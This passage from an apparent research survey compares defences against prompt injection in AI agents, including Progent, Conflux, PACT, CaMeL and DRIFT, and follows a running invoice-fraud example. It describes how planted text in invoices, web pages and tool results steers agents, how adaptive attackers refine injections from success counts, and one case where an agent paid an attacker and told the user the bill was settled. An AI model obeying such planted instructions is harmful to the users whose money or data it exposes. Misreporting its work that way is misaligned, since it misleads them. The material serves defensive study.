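They also approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's verdict has no effect in this setting, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the policy model resisted the planted instructions. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut attack success to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and having a human review the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero.

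The rules also helped models that were already hard to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. It applied a single policy to all the agents as a unit, so no agent could gain permissions by asking another.

On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the policy updates, but these raised the success rate only slightly. Two of the three just added fixed wording to the injection, so the test was much narrower than the searches Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences.

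*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies and for checking only tool calls, which lets a false summary reach the user unchecked. It also warns that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the limits. The solver addresses this last problem only if someone reviews the updates that loosen them. Its comparison covers only updates to an existing policy, so it offers no protection when a system writes a new policy from a poisoned session summary, as the modified version tested by Fei and colleagues did.

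Complete mediation is also hard to achieve. Users can install Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools without changing the agent's code. But the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through it.

### Rules on combinations

A developer can also limit which abilities an agent has at the same time, without writing a rule for each call. Willison advises users who mix tools from different makers to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outside communication, which he calls the lethal trifecta.

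The combination is easy to create by accident. A single GitHub tool server could open private code repositories, publish changes and read public issue reports, which anyone can write. An agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data left by, but they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves. Willison distrusts filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

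Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from theft to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must validate them in another reliable way. An email assistant could avoid combining all three by reading only mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or by sending only to trusted recipients, which limits C. An agent may also switch combinations during a session. It could research a subject on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

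Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. He also said that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege that prevents only the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

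The accounts assistant has all three properties, since it reads invoices from outside, consults company records and makes payments. A strict reading of the rule would require approval for every payment. By analogy with the email assistant, the company could instead limit C by letting the assistant pay only accounts in its supplier records. That would restrict who can be paid but not the amount, which would still come from the invoice.

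### Conflux: everyone who influenced the action must be allowed to take it

*Conflux*, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, applies an organisation's existing permissions to everyone whose text influenced an action.

Let A(d) be the recorded authors of a document or message d. For a run e in which the agent has read d₁ to dₙ, the principal context is:

PC(e) = A(d₁) ∪ A(d₂) ∪ … ∪ A(dₙ)

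The decision context for an action a adds everyone recorded as a source of the action's important arguments, such as the payee:

DC(e, a) = PC(e) ∪ Prov(a)

If P(u, a) means that person u currently has permission for action a, the system permits a only if:

DC(e, a) is known and not empty, and P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(e, a)

If one document in the context has an unknown author, Conflux treats the whole context as unknown and refuses the action. Reading more can therefore only reduce what an agent may do, similar to the looser form of Biba's model. But Conflux keeps the authors' names instead of a single integrity label, so the same person's text can be acceptable for one action and not for another.

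Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action breaks the rule under five assumptions:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the check.
2. The records name everyone whose input influenced the action, including anyone who controlled which messages reached the model.
3. The software applies the rule exactly as stated.
4. The action that runs is the one the system checked, and the system checks permissions again immediately before it runs.
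5. The decision context is known and not empty.

They call the second assumption the most contestable. It fails if a trusted employee copies an attacker's paragraph into a new document and the system records only the employee as the author. It also fails in their example of a gateway that withholds a message, because no record names the person who controls the gateway.

Records can name too many people as well as too few. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared two kinds of record in a symbolic test with 208 tasks that an agent could complete securely. Records that listed everyone who might have written a text named an average of 8.6 people per context, and the rule wrongly blocked 35 tasks. Records that listed only authenticated contributors named an average of 3.1, and the rule blocked none.

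No language model took part in that test, and the AgentDojo runs were read-only, so Conflux remains untested on agents that take actions.

### The invoice under Conflux

Once the assistant has read the invoice, its context contains text from the supplier, who may not order payments from the company's account. Conflux therefore blocks the payment even if the invoice is genuine.

Reordering the steps helps with some tasks. If the assistant must run the payroll and read the suppliers' mail, it should run the payroll first, while only employees have influenced it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. Reordering can't help with the invoice, because the assistant must read the amount the supplier wrote before it can pay.

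The bookkeeper's consent isn't enough either, because Conflux treats consent as a separate requirement that cannot replace a missing permission. In principle, she could delegate by granting the supplier permission for one payment, to the account on file, up to the amount of the order. Conflux specifies such single-use grants, with expiry dates, but the current version doesn't enable them at runtime. For now, the company would have to give the supplier a payment permission in its ordinary access system, which few finance departments would accept. The bookkeeper could also type the amount into a fresh session herself, but the assistant would then save her very little work.

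### Checking each argument

The rule is too coarse for the invoice because the supplier may legitimately influence one part of the payment but not another. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its system, PACT, on this distinction.

PACT gives every argument of a tool one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. Each argument has a minimum trust level and a list of forbidden origins. Every value carries the set of its sources O(v) and a trust level τ(v), from trusted constants at the top through the user's words and tool output to external text. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all the sources and the lowest trust level. Before a call runs, the program checks each value vᵢ against the minimum τᵢ and the forbidden origins Fᵢ for its argument:

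τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢ and O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅

In the invoice case, the account is a target, so an account number from an email fails the check. The amount doesn't fit any of the six roles well, because it is more than content but has to come from outside. PACT can handle this with a certificate. A trusted program could compare the amount with the purchase order and certify it for that argument only.

On 17 test scenarios in which the researchers supplied the correct origin of every value, PACT blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate calls. In AgentDojo, the software had to work out roles and origins itself. Fan and colleagues report 100% security on the three strongest of their five models, with these completion rates for ordinary tasks:

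| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The security result is less impressive than it looks because PACT had only one to three successful attacks to stop on each model. Without any defence, the three models already scored 96.3%, 96.3% and 88.9%, which corresponds to 26, 26 and 24 of AgentDojo's 27 injection tasks.

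The comparison may also be unfair to CaMeL. Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL and FIDES as systems that check each tool call as a whole, but both can apply different requirements to different arguments.

Finding out where a value came from is the hard part in practice. On 20 real tools, PACT's software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. It uses a language model for ambiguous values and chooses the less trusted label when the right one is unclear, so many of its mistakes probably block legitimate calls. But it sometimes gave tool output too much trust, which Fan and colleagues call the most important remaining failure. For example, if it attributed the thief's account number to the company's records, the payment would be allowed.

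### Checking whether the action should happen at all

A tool call can be wrong even when all its arguments are correct. For example, an email might cause the assistant to pay the right supplier the right amount a second time. Every argument would pass PACT's check, and PACT's scope excludes attacks on the choice of tool. Both payments would also satisfy the same Progent rule, because Progent checks each call separately.

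*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore requires three kinds of authority for each action. Every important field needs a source entitled to set it. The effect needs authorisation when the receiving program will interpret the text, as with a code change or a database command. The call itself needs permission to run now, and that permission is used up when the action runs. All three must refer to the same manifest, a record of the exact action. Permission for one payment therefore cannot authorise another, and a retry needs its own permission.

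Untrusted text can supply the value of a field only if the value passes a narrow check specific to that field. For example, a file path in an error log may determine which file the agent edits, once a program has validated the path, but not which command the agent runs. Copying the word "approved" from the same log into an approval field does not grant approval. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but if another agent reads the comment, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

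In 400 coding episodes with four open models, no unauthorised action got past the check, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the model's output could not be parsed, 61 never received authorisation for the effect, and 35 ran an authorised action that did not complete the task. Only some of a further 720 AgentDojo episodes used the full check, which allowed 204 actions, all of them authorised.

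These zeros show that the software enforced its policies, but not that the policies were right. To write the policies for 24 kinds of action, Santos-Grueiro classified 149 fields and wrote 141 tests. An audit of the first version found 18 problems, including fields that accepted approval in ordinary language. An accounts department would have to do the same work for its payment tools, and repeat it whenever a tool changed.

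Even a complete set of such checks may miss harm that builds up over many permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement and limits on aggregation as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

### Approval by a person

In all these systems, a legitimate action eventually comes up that the rules don't cover, and a person has to decide whether to allow it. In information-flow control, the person's approval is an endorsement, which gives an untrusted value authority for one particular use.

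To do that sensibly, she needs to see the action that will run, including its actual values. The agent's own description is unreliable because the text that misled the agent may have shaped it. For this reason, Conflux uses stored records to work out who influenced an action, though Buckley and Schroeder de Witt list usable explanations of a refusal as unfinished work. For a payment, the screen should show the account number in the call beside the one in the supplier records, and state that the new number came from an email. A button labelled "Approve payment to Northgate Paper?" would hide the changed account number. As in Louck's design, the approval should cover only the values she saw.

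Approval is weaker if people stop reading the requests. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and Willison has made the same point about CaMeL. There is little evidence about how often this happens with agents. Shi and colleagues found no successful attacks under human review, but they assumed a security-conscious user who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and rejects malicious addresses. Their careless user, who approves everything, let through only 1.0% of attacks, mostly because the policy model rarely proposed anything dangerous. Neither result measures how real users respond after many requests in a day.

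The number of approval requests is easier to control than her attention. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that required approval. Under a strict reading of the Rule of Two, the accounts assistant would request approval for every invoice, whereas a rule on the payee would require it only for a new supplier or a changed account. She is more likely to examine a few unusual requests each month, which are where the fraud would be, than hundreds of identical ones.

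For some tasks, an agent must either get approval or refuse. The company's records can't confirm a new supplier's account number or a genuine change of bank, because the information is new and comes from outside. The agent faces the same choice when a user asks it to follow a stranger's document and the steps include something irreversible. A rule can detect that an action lacks authorisation, but only someone with the authority to approve the action can do so.

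Meta notes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. It is researching whether a second, supervising agent could give the approvals instead, but untrusted text might mislead that agent too. An assistant that processes invoices overnight can pay the ones that match the records and hold the rest until the bookkeeper arrives.

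## Independent tests, costs and use in products

A defence's designers usually choose the tasks, attacks and policies for its first tests. Independent tests are rarer and mostly cover the same few systems, including Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT. DRIFT, a 2025 defence, plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request and has a model judge any departure from the plan.

### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

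Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 for LaunchSafe, a security vendor. They did not design Progent, but LaunchSafe's own products, like Progent, check actions outside the model.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. In three AgentDojo environments, they paired the first eight user tasks with every injection task, and they ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, so that the model updating the policy might permit it.

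| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

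Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model writes the policy and reconsiders it as the agent works.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably more because the attack was weak than because Progent was strong. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. The success counts are also small. Over all three runs, the Slack rates correspond to about 13 successes for the standard attack and 5 for the adaptive one, out of 120 attempts each. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better, with about 8 successes compared with 4 for the standard attack, out of 216 attempts each. The three runs used the same tasks and attack texts with the agent's randomness turned off, so they show that the measurement is stable, but not that other attacks would fail.

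Workspace can't be used to measure how well Progent blocks attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. In one Workspace run, the model read a command planted in a calendar entry but only answered the user's question about her appointments. Excluding Workspace, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6%.

A stronger agent might carry out attacks that a 7-billion-parameter model fails to complete, and a stronger policy writer might be harder to fool or might grant permissions that the small one didn't. Narisetty and colleagues also tried only one attack template. They didn't search for better wording or try to reach the attacker's goal using only permitted actions. Misuse of permitted actions is the main danger for an assistant that is allowed to make payments.

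### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defences still let agents finish work that nobody can fully plan in advance. It has 60 tasks in which the agent discovers necessary steps as it goes. For example, a shop's checkout page may carry an instruction to log in first, and logging in may require a code sent by email. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish. The tasks offer more tools than AgentDojo's and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5.

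Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing this kind of replanning. Costa and colleagues count about 20 in a broader category, tasks whose next step depends on the data.

The table shows the share of tasks each system completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate over 560 cases.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
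| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, so it cannot add the login step. *DRIFT* (2025) had already reported that CaMeL completed none of the six open-ended AgentDojo tasks. According to Li and colleagues, Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and its errors build up until it blocks nearly everything useful. DRIFT can depart from its first plan but still relies on it too much.

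AgentDyn and DRIFT share three authors, so DRIFT's lead is not independent evidence. The test also disadvantages systems that ask for help, because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its task without asking for confirmation. They did this because the undefended agents kept stopping to ask. A company that lets its bookkeeper approve unexpected steps would lose fewer tasks, but she would have to be available.

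Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model instead of restricting its actions, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. Li and colleagues consider it a much more practical choice. But they tested it with AgentDojo's standard attack, and adaptive attacks have beaten Meta-SecAlign in nearly every case.

### A cheap attacker that learns from its successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that writes new injections for each defence it tests. A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a ranked list of earlier injections and the number of times each one worked. It proposes reasons why some failed, writes a new version, and receives that version's success count. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new text. The attacker has no access to the target model's internals, the defence or the user's request. It needs only the success counts,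 which a thief could get by checking how many payments had arrived.

Ma and colleagues tested this against ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases, excluding the Workspace suite. The table gives results for an older small model and a newer one.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
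| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (a model removes injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
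| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE (checks where sensitive values came from) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

PIGuard scored perfectly against the fixed attack but poorly against the adaptive one. The defences that restrict actions held up much better. DRIFT was the weakest of these in relative terms, because the attack success rate against it more than doubled on every model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model inside DRIFT that checks whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, since an attacker can write text to influence its output. Across five models, all the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel environment, with none in banking or Slack.

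A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than in these tests. Ma and colleagues required every final injection to be new, even when an old one worked better, so the adaptive column is sometimes the lower of the two. To save money, they also prepared the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against a different supporting model from the one in the final test. Increasing the number of rounds from six to twelve raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%.

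The team is independent of Progent and CaMeL, but four of its members designed ROPE and two worked on DRIFT. They ran each test once, and one percentage point is about four cases, so small gaps between defences are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The newer models resist most of these attacks without an added defense. The adaptive attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 1.8% of the time. Adding DRIFT lowered that to 1.5% but cut the share of completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. On these figures alone, few companies would accept that trade. It is easier to justify when an attacker can keep trying or when a successful attack could trigger a payment that nobody can reverse.

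### How much the user leaves open

AutoDojo also sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and every detail, such as a new postal address. Other requests name the action but leave details to a document, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file. The most open requests leave the action itself to the document, such as a request to carry out a to-do list on a web page.

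Against GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of cases with details left open and 54.2% of cases with the action left open. With Progent, the rates were 3.1%, 10.1% and 8.3%. Only four AgentDojo tasks leave the action open, so the 54.2% figure comes from just 24 cases. The rise with PIGuard still makes sense, because planted text doesn't need to look like an interruption when the user has asked the agent to take its instructions from a document.

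The invoice belongs in the middle group, with 36 of the 57 tasks, and Ma and colleagues describe a very similar run. A user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed the standard injection because it contained obvious commands. The adaptive version presented the attacker's account as ordinary payment details, and PIGuard passed the bill on unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

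### One defence, several prices

Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent hardly affected the number of tasks completed. Outside tests give a wide range of answers:

| Test | Agent's model | Completed without Progent | Completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty, AgentDojo under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Ma, AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Ma, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% |
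| Ma, AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Li, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% |

Part of the difference on AgentDojo may come from the model that wrote the policies. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o, as Shi and colleagues had, while Narisetty and colleagues used the small Qwen model. On AgentDyn, even GPT-4o wrote policies that blocked most of the work. A published completion rate is therefore a poor guide to how much completion would fall on a company's own tasks.

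CaMeL's cost depends on labour as well as on the model. Ma and colleagues didn't run it on AgentDyn because somebody would have had to write extensive policies for each environment. Missing policies, along with the fixed plan, may therefore have contributed to the zeros that Li and colleagues found.

### Repeated attempts

Most of these rates describe one attempt per case, but an attacker who can send one email can send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

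P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, so the attempts were not independent.

One likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that attempts never succeed on 37% of the test cases and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The overall success rates would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly what the testers measured. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, so they don't establish that this is what happened. But any variation between cases makes the success rate over repeated attempts lower than the simple formula gives, because the cases where no attempt has yet succeeded are increasingly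 the hard ones.

That is only partly reassuring for a company. If its assistant is one of the easy cases, the risk of a successful attack keeps rising towards certainty, and the company can't tell from the average whether it is.

Narisetty and colleagues say the figures come from coding environments, whereas The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. Opus 4.5 did better on that benchmark than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, against which attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time.

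An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for the next model, Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

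### What developers report about newer models

Developers say that their 2026 models resist injections better, but their main claims are hard to compare. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result to that date on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But on coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", a comparison that does not show how much risk remains.

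Results also depend on whether the injection is direct or indirect. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 became more resistant to direct injections, but its results on indirect ones meant that an agent's security depended on the permissions and controls around the model. An accounts assistant mostly faces indirect injections.

A buyer needs at least two further figures: the attack success rate after many attempts and the rate with the product's safeguards switched on. When VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three leading developers, only Anthropic had published both. Without the rate after many attempts, a buyer can't tell whether a model with a low single-attempt rate always resists or gives way on the fiftieth email.

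### What products do with untrusted input

Deployed agents no longer rely on the model alone. In coding agents such as Codex, a second model may review a risky action before it runs. This reviewer is only as reliable as the harness's record of what the user said, as Fei and colleagues found with session summaries.

Microsoft's experimental FIDES feature gives a stronger guarantee than a reviewing model does, but only if the developer labels the sources correctly and sets a policy for each tool.

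Browser agents can undermine the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. An agent may have access to every site where the user is logged in, and it carries information between them as part of its job. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. If the bookkeeper used one of those four to look at a supplier's catalogue, a planted line on the page might make the agent read data from her company's online bank. The browser would still block the page's own code from reading that data, but the agent would read it on the page's behalf.

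TechRepublic advises companies to have application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user may do. It also recommends keeping human approval mandatory for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations, including in products such as ChatGPT Work. For payments, this is the strict reading of Meta's Rule of Two and shares its drawback of frequent approval requests.

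### Whether anyone can solve it

Developers and security bodies largely agree that better models will not eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which Narisetty and colleagues cite as a concession by the industry. The statement is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells agents and would gain from promising the opposite. David C reached a similar conclusion for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At an industry conference in London in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

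Ma and colleagues add a practical reason to doubt that filters will ever catch up with attackers. A developer can train a detector on the injections that got past it, but an attacker can run the same search again on each retrained detector.

That argument is weaker against a program that checks where a payee came from, because new wording doesn't change the source. The difficulty returns when the user wants an outside document to decide what happens, as with a new supplier's bank details or a meeting request that should go straight into the calendar. Systems such as CaMeL and RTBAS then ask the user, so the attacker can try to deceive the user instead of the model. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, and say that nobody yet has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.
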